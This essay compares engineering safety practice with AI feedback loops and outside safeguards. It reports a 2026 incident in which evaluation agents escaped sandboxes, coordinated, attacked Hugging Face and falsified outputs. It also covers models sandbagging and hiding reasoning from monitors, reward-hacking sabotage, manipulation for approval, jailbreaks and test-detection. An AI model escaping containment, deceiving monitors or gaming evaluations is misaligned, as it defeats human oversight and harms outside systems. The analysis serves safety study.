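Using different equipment in each safety layer reduces the number of causes of failure the layers share, but the parts that fail have to be different too. American nuclear plants often have both electric and steam-driven pumps for emergency feedwater, so that losing electricity doesn't stop them all. In 1998 both kinds failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee because they had similar packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft. The NRC warns that buying from a different manufacturer does not guarantee a different design. The CANDU's two shutdown systems, one using falling rods and the other an injected liquid, are a more convincing example of diversity because they have so little in common.

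Physically separating safety layers protects them from being disabled by the same fire or flood. The diesel generator that survived at Fukushima was air-cooled, so it did not depend on the flooded seawater pumps, and the water did not reach it or its electrical equipment. Diversity in cooling was not enough to keep two other air-cooled generators at the plant usable, because the flood reached their switchgear.

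Regular testing limits how long a hidden fault can last. If a safeguard develops a hidden fault about once in ten years and technicians test it once a year, it will be out of action about 5 per cent of the time, because the average fault lasts half a year before a test finds it. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4 per cent. Testing the layers on different days, with different technicians, also makes it less likely that one person will leave them all in the same faulty state. But no routine test covers a hazard that nobody has thought of. To find such hazards, operators have to investigate odd readings, as the staff at Fermi 1 could have done in the summer of 1966. Touran (2022) also concludes from the Fermi 1 accident that a reactor needs instruments that can detect a blocked flow early.

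Safeguards should also be hard to switch off, especially for people under pressure to keep a plant running. But if a safeguard can itself cause an accident, as MCAS could, the operator needs a quick way to stop it. Designers can often meet both needs by limiting what the safeguard can do, so that a pilot can overpower it without disabling it. When a shutdown system or scrubber must be taken out of service for maintenance, the plant can require a second person's approval, display the bypass in the control room, and stop the hazardous process if nobody restores the safeguard within a fixed time.

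## Which feedback loops in learned AI systems can run away

Safeguards can share a weakness on any machine, stable or not, but the limits on speed and control authority that mattered so much for the X-29 and the RBMK apply only where a feedback loop amplifies a disturbance. Whether those limits apply to an AI system depends on whether it contains such loops and how strong they are.

### What counts as instability in an AI system

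A language model consists of many numbers, called weights, which developers adjust during training and then usually leave fixed. A fixed model may be wrong often, or in dangerous ways, without its errors causing larger ones. If an AI agent, a model that takes actions such as running programs, has a 1 per cent chance of ruining its task at each step, it will fail about 63 per cent of hundred-step tasks. The agent is unreliable, but it is not unstable in the way an aircraft can be, because the risk is the same at step 90 as at step 1.

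Instability requires a system's output to feed back into its input. Even a language model with fixed weights has this feedback, because it produces text piece by piece and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues showed that each time a model repeated a phrase, the probability of another repetition went up. This positive feedback can make a model repeat a single sentence over and over. But the feedback is limited, because a probability cannot exceed one and the loop ends when the text does.

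Such a loop, like the one between a microphone and loudspeaker, runs away only if its gain is above one. At a gain of 1.1, growth continues until something stops it, such as a shortage of money or a person switching it off. A gain of 0.5 still doubles the effect of whatever enters the loop, because 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on adds up to 2. So evidence that a loop speeds something up doesn't show that it can run away.

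### AI that speeds up AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good described the best-known loop in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all such work could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why this doesn't follow. Improvements usually get harder to find as a technology advances. If a machine's extra ability makes up for only part of the extra difficulty, progress slows even with no people involved.

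Their model follows algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. More efficient methods produce more capable models, which make researchers more productive, which leads to more efficient methods. The loop gain is the product of three terms:

G = r × e × c

Here r is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent, e is how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and c is how strongly capability responds to efficiency. If G is above one, the acceleration sustains itself without any growth in staff or computing power.

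Cunningham and colleagues took r as 1, because efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. So the loop sustains itself if 4.5 extra points at least double research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15 per cent per point.

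The estimate of the actual figure comes from a survey of engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, after a period in which the models' scores had risen by 16 points. That is a 9 per cent rise in productivity per point, so doubling the efficiency would raise research productivity by only about half. On these figures, the gain is about 0.56, and an improvement would eventually grow to a little over twice its original size.

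The engineers' estimate is probably too high, and research depends on computing power as well as their work, so the true gain over that period may have been lower. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and the result is sensitive to r. The same paper lists a 2026 estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. Using that instead of the tripling, with nothing else changed, would make the gain about 1.2. Faster growth in research effort would lower the gain, and there are signs of such growth. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

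The writer and technologist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which would put the gain at about 0.1 to 0.2. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

### Why the time round the research loop matters

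Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition in a different way. His reproduction number, R, compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how quickly research gets harder. R plays the same role as k in a reactor, so improvements compound from one generation of models to the next only if R is above one.

An improvement can't return until developers have trained a new model, tested it and given it to their researchers. If this takes a time τ, Burtsev finds that the growth rate cannot exceed

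(ln R)/τ

however fast the research goes. With R at 1.2 and a cycle of six months, a small lead would take at least 1.9 years to double. The delay slows growth much as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's pile. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, similarly concludes that capability cannot head towards infinity within a finite time unless the time round the loop rapidly shrinks to zero.

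The comparison with neutrons is limited because a developer can shorten training and testing, perhaps with the help of AI, whereas physics fixes how long a delayed neutron takes to appear. Cutting the cycle from six months to one month would multiply the maximum growth rate by six at the same R.

Burtsev also shows that measuring one company's gain may not be enough. If two companies each have an internal gain of 0.7, and each picks up another 0.4 from the other's advances through papers, shared software and staff who change jobs, either would be damped alone, but their combined gain is 1.1, which is above 1 and so can run away.

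The main damping on the loop comes from the growing difficulty of research, along with shortages of computing power, data and human judgement. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches speeds up the harvest for a while, then leaves the high fruit to people. A taller robot would do better, so the damping depends on how fast agents' abilities grow compared with the difficulty of the remaining research.

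### What measurements at Anthropic show

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. Anthropic's own models rated Claude as leading 26 per cent of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Even if the ratings are accurate, the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure loop gain, because it doesn't show how much faster the next model arrives.

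METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring the pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

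METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough estimate as 80 per cent.

A damped feedback loop can double the pace of progress without running away. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, if staff and computing power grow steadily, capability eventually grows at a rate proportional to 1/(1 − G), where G is the loop's gain. A rise in the gain from zero to 0.47 would multiply the pace by 1.9. If the gain had started at 0.2, the same speedup would put it at about 0.58 now. Both figures are close to the 0.56 from the engineers' survey. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations depend on Anthropic's data and Cunningham works at METR.

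The same formula also gives reason for concern. A further rise in the gain from 0.47 to 0.74 would double the pace again, and nobody outside the company could easily tell that loop from one whose gain had just passed 1.

The measurement has several weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders have to take much of the result on trust.

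In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. If they are even roughly right, the gap between that figure and the company's twofold gain suggests that something is damping the feedback loop. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop faster progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion.

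thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. Anthropic's own estimates of the acceleration had gone from at least 1.5 to 1.7 within weeks, and METR's was 1.9. But the last step came partly from adding unreleased models to the data, so the three numbers don't form a clean trend.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 9 November the company judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible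 that the models of July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Doubling the pace of progress is a useful warning threshold, but the loop does not start to sustain itself at that point.

### Training on approval

Developers often train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Because human ratings are slow and expensive, they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings, and then adjust the first model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Any answer that the reward model overrates becomes more common.

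Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against a small one, the small model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For one method, which generates many answers and keeps the best, the large model's score followed

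score = d(a − bd)

where d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the whole improvement has gone. Larger reward models put off the decline.

With a fixed reward model, the drift stops at a definite level. Developers also add a penalty for moving away from the original model. At the best trade-off between reward and penalty, an answer that earns D more reward than another has its odds relative to that answer multiplied by exp(D/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If a model originally flatters the user in 1 per cent of its answers, and flattery earns an extra 0.5, the share of flattering answers rises to 60 per cent when λ is 0.1 and to 99.6 per cent when λ is 0.05. A small bias in the reward can therefore change the model's behaviour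 a great deal.

Users close the loop when their reactions to one version help to train the next. In an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. OpenAI thought its changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Automatic tests and a trial with a small group of users gave good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It finished the release on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April, after the model's praise of users and agreement with them had become obvious.

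Three days was soon enough because this loop is slow, running only once per round of training. OpenAI stopped it before the ratings the flattering model received could shape a successor. The case shows that approval can push a model's behavior in a bad direction, but not that the push grows from one round to the next.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a model over several rounds on feedback from users played by other models. It learned to manipulate them for approval. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were susceptible, it learned to recognise them and treated the others normally, which would make the problem hard to find in average ratings. It is still unknown whether real users would reward each step enough to keep the loop growing.

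### Training on the output of earlier models

As AI-written text spreads across the internet, new models learn partly from the output of old ones. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues tested an extreme version of this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Quality fell over the generations. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10 per cent of the original text in each round, the damage was minor.

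Rare material disappears first, because a limited sample often misses it and the next model is then not trained on it. For example, if each generation draws 100 numbers from the previous generation's bell curve and fits a new bell curve to them in the standard way, the average variance (a measure of spread) shrinks by 1 per cent each time and halves in about 69 generations.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues asked in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) what happens if developers add the new text to the old instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model that they could solve exactly, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so after a hundred it is a hundred times the first. If the data accumulate, the nth generation adds only 1/n² as much error as the first, and the total never exceeds

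1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64

times the first generation's error. They found the same contrast in experiments with language models and with models that generate images and molecules.

Even the worst case, in which each model trains only on the previous model's output, is milder than a reactor runaway. Each model inherits all of the previous model's error and adds a similar amount. This is a gain of exactly one, so the error grows linearly, not exponentially. Adding real data brings the gain below one. If half of every training set stayed real, a simple linear model would inherit half of the previous error, and the total error would stay below twice the first model's error.

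Real data don't fully solve the problem. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues argue in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even a small share of generated text can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. They use "collapse" to mean this limit on improvement, whereas Shumailov and colleagues mean that each successive model gets worse. Developers can also filter generated material, which is easiest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. But it is hard to tell which text on the internet came from a model.

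### Agents that react to their effects and to each other

Each cycle of the loops described so far requires training a new model. Deployed agents can form much faster loops, because their actions change the situation they respond to next. Pan, Jones and colleagues demonstrated this in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), using models that were no longer being trained. In one experiment, an agent wrote posts for a social network and revised them based on which earlier posts had attracted more attention. Over successive rounds, the posts became more engaging and also more toxic, although nobody had asked for toxic posts.

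Two programs that each look harmless alone can form a runaway loop when they react to each other. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook on flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to undercut it slightly. The other's set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. The gain for each full round of repricing was therefore 0.9983 × 1.27, or about 1.27, and the programs completed one round a day. The price doubled about every three days and reached nearly 24 million dollars before somebody stepped in. These programs followed simple rules and were not learned systems, but a learned agent that sets prices or places bids can take part in the same kind of loop.

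Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated a more dangerous case with AI agents in *Agent Smith* (2024). Up to a million agents, all running the same model, talked in random pairs and could pass each other images from memory. The researchers gave one agent a doctored image that made it misbehave and also made it likely to pass the image on. Nearly all the agents were infected after about 30 rounds. If c is the infected share, the spread follows

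dc/dt = (b/2)c(1 − c) − rc

where b is the chance that an infected agent passes the image on when its turn comes to do so, and r is the chance per round that an infected agent recovers. While c is small, this is the growth equation for an unstable machine, with p = b/2 − r. If b is 1 and no agent recovers, the infected share doubles every 1.4 rounds. If r is more than half of b, the infection dies out.

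This loop can clearly amplify itself, and the condition for stopping it is precise. But the researchers designed the image to spread, and because every agent used the same model, one weakness left them all vulnerable. Using different models, reducing contact between agents and regularly clearing their memory would all lower the gain. Around 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, but that number doesn't show how many others each agent drew in, or whether they were reacting to one another or to a shared task. No one has measured the gain for agents in ordinary use.

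### Emergent misalignment is fragility

Training an AI model on a narrow task can change its behaviour much more widely, which looks like a runaway but involves no feedback loop. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws but no other bad behaviour. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, for instance by saying that AI should enslave people. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code to teach a class, which suggests that the model had learned something about intentions and not just about code.

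The model was fragile, because a small change in training had a large and unexpected effect on its conduct. But the rate of harmful answers stays at 20 per cent once training stops, because those answers don't go back into the weights. The change also appears to be reversible. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred examples of good conduct largely restored such a model. In engineering terms, the model is like a brittle part, which needs careful handling and inspection rather than a faster controller.

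Fragility can still create a feedback loop if the affected model helps build or supervise the next one. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model whose cheating on coding tasks led to wider misconduct. When they asked it to work on software for detecting such cheating, it sabotaged the work about 12 per cent of the time. A successor trained with weaker detection might cheat more, completing the loop, but the researchers did not test this.

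### How strong and how fast the loops are

The four loops differ as much in speed as in strength.

| Loop | Time for one trip | What damps it | Evidence on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Months | Harder problems; limited computing power and data | Probably below one in 2025 and early 2026, and rising; no direct measurement |
| Approval | One round of training | Penalties for drift; other rewards; withdrawal of the model | Strong but limited effect within one round; unmeasured over many rounds with real users |
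| Model output | One generation of models | Real data; filters | About one if new text replaces the old; below one if developers keep real data |
| Agents | Seconds to days | Limits on contact and spending; varied models; memory resets | Above one in pricing programs and simulated infections; unmeasured in ordinary use |

Loops among agents are therefore the only ones that researchers have shown to amplify themselves exponentially, and also the fastest. The research loop is slower, but misjudging its gain would matter most, because that loop changes the capability of every later system.

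Better data could narrow this uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish their spending on AI labour for research, the computing power used for models trained since 2024, and randomised trials in which some researchers get a more capable model than others. Such trials would measure e, the least certain term in the gain. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report on the company's own analysis within weeks.

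## How far outside safeguards can hold an AI system

Nobody has measured the gain of most feedback loops in learned AI systems, so developers have to choose safeguards without knowing exactly what they must overcome. Many safeguards leave the model unchanged. Filters block dangerous requests or answers. Monitors, often AI models themselves, check what a model writes and does and raise an alarm if they detect a problem. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where a model can run programs without reaching other systems. Access limits determine who can use a model and what it can reach. A developer can also pause a model or its training.

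The record of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants suggests six conditions for judging outside safeguards. A safeguard has to act before the trouble grows too large, and it needs enough authority to stop it. It needs accurate information. It should not fail for the same reason as the other safeguards, and it has to be running when the trouble starts. Its designers also have to understand the system well enough to meet the other five conditions.

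### The July 2026 incident

An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 tested several of these conditions at once. It happened during ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the tasks in sandboxes, without the filters it uses on released products, to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

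OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the sandboxes shared a software service. The agents used this service to leave each other messages, and they reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in it. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

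Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents soon worked out which answers the scoring program would accept, but their written reasoning shows that they expected it to check how they had found those answers too. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how answers were found, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

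Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. OpenAI's August technical report gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alarm leads staff to the messages, but they decide not to stop the test |
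| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the shared service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents find new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A security alarm starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and stops the tests |

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases of models reaching real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April. A configuration mistake is easier to prevent than an unknown flaw, but both left a model connected to systems that its developers thought it could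 not reach.

### How fast a safeguard has to act

After the incident, OpenAI set itself response times. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

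A one-hour response would probably have been fast enough in July. METR found that more than 50 agents had joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message. If that took four hours, the number of agents doubled about every 43 minutes and would have grown to about 2.6 times its size during an hour's delay. This estimate is rough, and it doesn't separate agents drawn in by others from those that found the board themselves. But the agents broke into Hugging Face more than two days after the first message, and OpenAI took about eleven days to stop them.

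The engineering limit on delay therefore also applies to groups of agents, but people and procedures caused most of the delay in July. Staff had looked into the messages on 27 June and let the test continue. OpenAI now wants to shut down the most serious cases automatically. This would remove the human delay, but false alarms would also stop legitimate work.

Engineers can also make software wait for its safeguard, which reactor physics does not allow. In OpenAI's "auto-review" system, a second model checks any action that needs special permission before the agent can carry it out, and can block the action or ask the user. OpenAI ran this system on records of the July attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. But every check takes time, so developers have a reason to limit how many actions need one.

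### Stopping a model and all its copies

Unlike a flight controller, a developer has in principle complete authority over its own model, because a model does nothing when the computers running it are off. But in July OpenAI had difficulty finding everything it needed to switch off. It stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of research models, but on 29 July it found one more saved version in light use and shut that down too.

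The agents had also gained administrator rights on some of OpenAI's own computers, and responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts agents had created. An agent with enough access could disable the safeguards meant to control it, whereas a gust of wind can't reprogram an aircraft's flight computer. Developers therefore have to keep the shutdown controls out of the agents' reach, much as the CANDU's designers put the shutdown rods where a burst cooling pipe could not disturb them.

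Filters are also limited because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that filters trained on written rules cut the success rate of automated attacks on a model from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. In a public challenge soon afterwards, one participant still found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards for nearly every dangerous question.

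The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found universal jailbreaks in every system tested. But the institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. A filter, like the controller of an unstable aircraft, works only against disturbances up to a certain size. The need for seven hours of expert work will stop most casual attackers, but a determined group can do that much work.

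### Training pauses as emergency shutdowns

A training pause is an AI developer's closest equivalent to a reactor scram, and OpenAI used several in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a pause that began before the company knew about the Hugging Face attack. Employees had been trying out a model built to work for long periods, and it took kinds of unwanted actions that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew the model, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access.

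The later pauses affected training itself, including reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. OpenAI attributed the August pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety policy. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

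Press accounts of the September pause differed. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. By 23 October, when OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company was resuming frontier training behind stronger defences.

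| What OpenAI paused | Trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Internal access to a long-running model | Unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed | Limited access restored by 20 July |
| Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | Hugging Face incident | Resumed one workload at a time |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The incident and Astra's possible cyber ability | Lasted two weeks |
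| Largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same | Restarted on 28 August |
| Training and tool use of the most capable models | Agents reaching outside systems | Training resuming by 23 October |

Restarting safely was harder than stopping. OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about before the restart on 7 July, but agents found new ones within a day. A pause removes the hazard only while it lasts, so its value depends on what the developer changes before resuming. OpenAI changed much more after the Hugging Face attack. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) recommends training frontier models without live internet access and reports that the company has held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons.

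These shutdowns also depended on the company whose research they delayed. A regulator sets the minimum performance for a CANDU reactor's shutdown systems. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop any system that it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but its own staff decide what is sufficient while competitors continue to train their systems.

### What monitors can see

Monitors often read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering or acting. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI improved these monitors after the attack using examples of the behaviour they had missed, and they may not detect a different kind of incident. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that METR's investigation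 did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, so the estimate is OpenAI's alone.

Chains of thought have since become less informative. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could control its chain of thought better and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI's more detailed safety document calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

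OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed Astra to hide. They show what the model can do, but other tests suggested that it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misconduct by Astra about half as often. But the number of flags would also halve if Astra behaved no better and monitors detected half as large a share of its bad actions. Developers therefore need some evidence of good conduct that does not depend on the same monitors.

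Architecture may partly explain the decline. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so more of the computation can happen before the model writes anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the method until a model's reasoning was completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

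The data-rate theorem sets a minimum rate at which a controller must receive information, but engineers cannot calculate it for an AI model because nobody knows the relevant growth rate. The general requirement still applies, and an AI system can also alter the measurements. METR found falsified outputs in about 7 per cent of the agent records it examined. All were small and easy to notice, and the investigators saw no successful change to the master records after the fact. But the agents had been looking for ways to hide cheating from the scoring program, so the falsified outputs were more than random errors.

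There can also be too much information to review. METR had about 1,300 records, each so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they considered often unreliable. Detectors that read a model's internal activity could provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. OpenAI already uses such detectors as the first stage of its monitoring, and it concluded from the Astra results that it needs ways of checking a model beyond its chain of thought.

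### Whether safeguards share a weakness

Most of OpenAI's usual safeguards were off during the July tests, so they cannot have failed together. The shared service was a common weakness in the isolation that remained, and a method that worked for one agent soon worked for hundreds. OpenAI's technical report recommends several independent controls for each security goal and advises designers to assume that a model may also attack the controls.

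Independence is harder to achieve when the safeguards are also AI models. OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. If a monitor and the model it checks were trained on similar data with similar methods, they may miss the same things, as the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. In July, some agents refused to join the attack, calling it unethical, while others running the same model did not refuse. But these differences were easily lost. One agent wrote that it should not harm real outside systems, then proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline.

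Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether methods for making models themselves safe would also fail together, and compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. One is that developers may skip a method that makes a model much more expensive or less capable. Others are very high or suddenly rising capability, deception that appears early in training, collusion between AI systems, and emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes wider misconduct. A method may also fail if checking a task is about as hard as doing it, or if good conduct learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

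| Method | How it works | What might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers | High capability, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard checking, poor carry-over |
| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers using written rules | The same, plus collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same as for AI feedback |
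| Debate | Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge | High capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard checking, poor carry-over; perhaps cost |
| Representation engineering | Engineers adjust internal patterns linked to ideas such as honesty | Early deception, poor carry-over |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost, high capability; perhaps collusion |
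| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a new model learns from the combined results | Cost, early deception, collusion, poor carry-over |

The three methods that take the fewest resources to add to present training are human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, and they share five of the seven weaknesses. Poor generalization might defeat every method except Scientist AI. Debate and representation engineering share only that weakness, so Dung and Mai recommend studying how to combine them.

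Dung and Mai's comparison is exploratory, and it probably shows more overlap than a random selection of weaknesses would, because they deliberately chose conditions that might affect many methods. It also doesn't estimate how likely each condition is, or whether two vulnerable methods would fail on the same occasion. They excluded monitoring and other outside controls, but considered them promising because they work so differently from the methods they compared. If the methods used in training do tend to fail together, developers need outside safeguards more, and have more reason to make sure those safeguards don't depend on the same assumptions.

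### Safeguards that were not running

Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its frontier training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the attack happened. Those evaluations also ran without the instructions and software that restrain OpenAI's products. In later tests, adding these reduced the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task by a factor of more than 100.

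OpenAI left some safeguards off because a filter that blocks hacking would prevent a test from measuring how well a model can hack. Developers need that measurement to decide how strong the filter should be. During such a test, therefore, the model is most capable of harm and the filters are weakest. The Chernobyl accident also happened during a test, after operators had blocked an automatic shutdown. OpenAI could have kept monitoring on without spoiling the result, because monitoring can raise an alarm without interfering in the task.

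OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever Astra uses tools. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use. A company that wants to monitor its models can spare that much, but it is enough to tempt a company short of computing power to cut back on monitoring.

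A developer can make an AI model stop whenever its monitor stops, much as a reactor's control rod falls when its magnet loses power. The model therefore doesn't need a safeguard that never stops, unlike the X-29. OpenAI is working on similar equipment that ends an evaluation if on-call staff don't respond quickly to an alarm.

### How much developers need to understand

Engineers could design the CANDU's shutdown systems because they could calculate how much reactivity a broken pipe would add. Developers have no comparable way to calculate when an AI model will misbehave, so they rely on tests, which can mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model that does so might behave well only when it detects a test.

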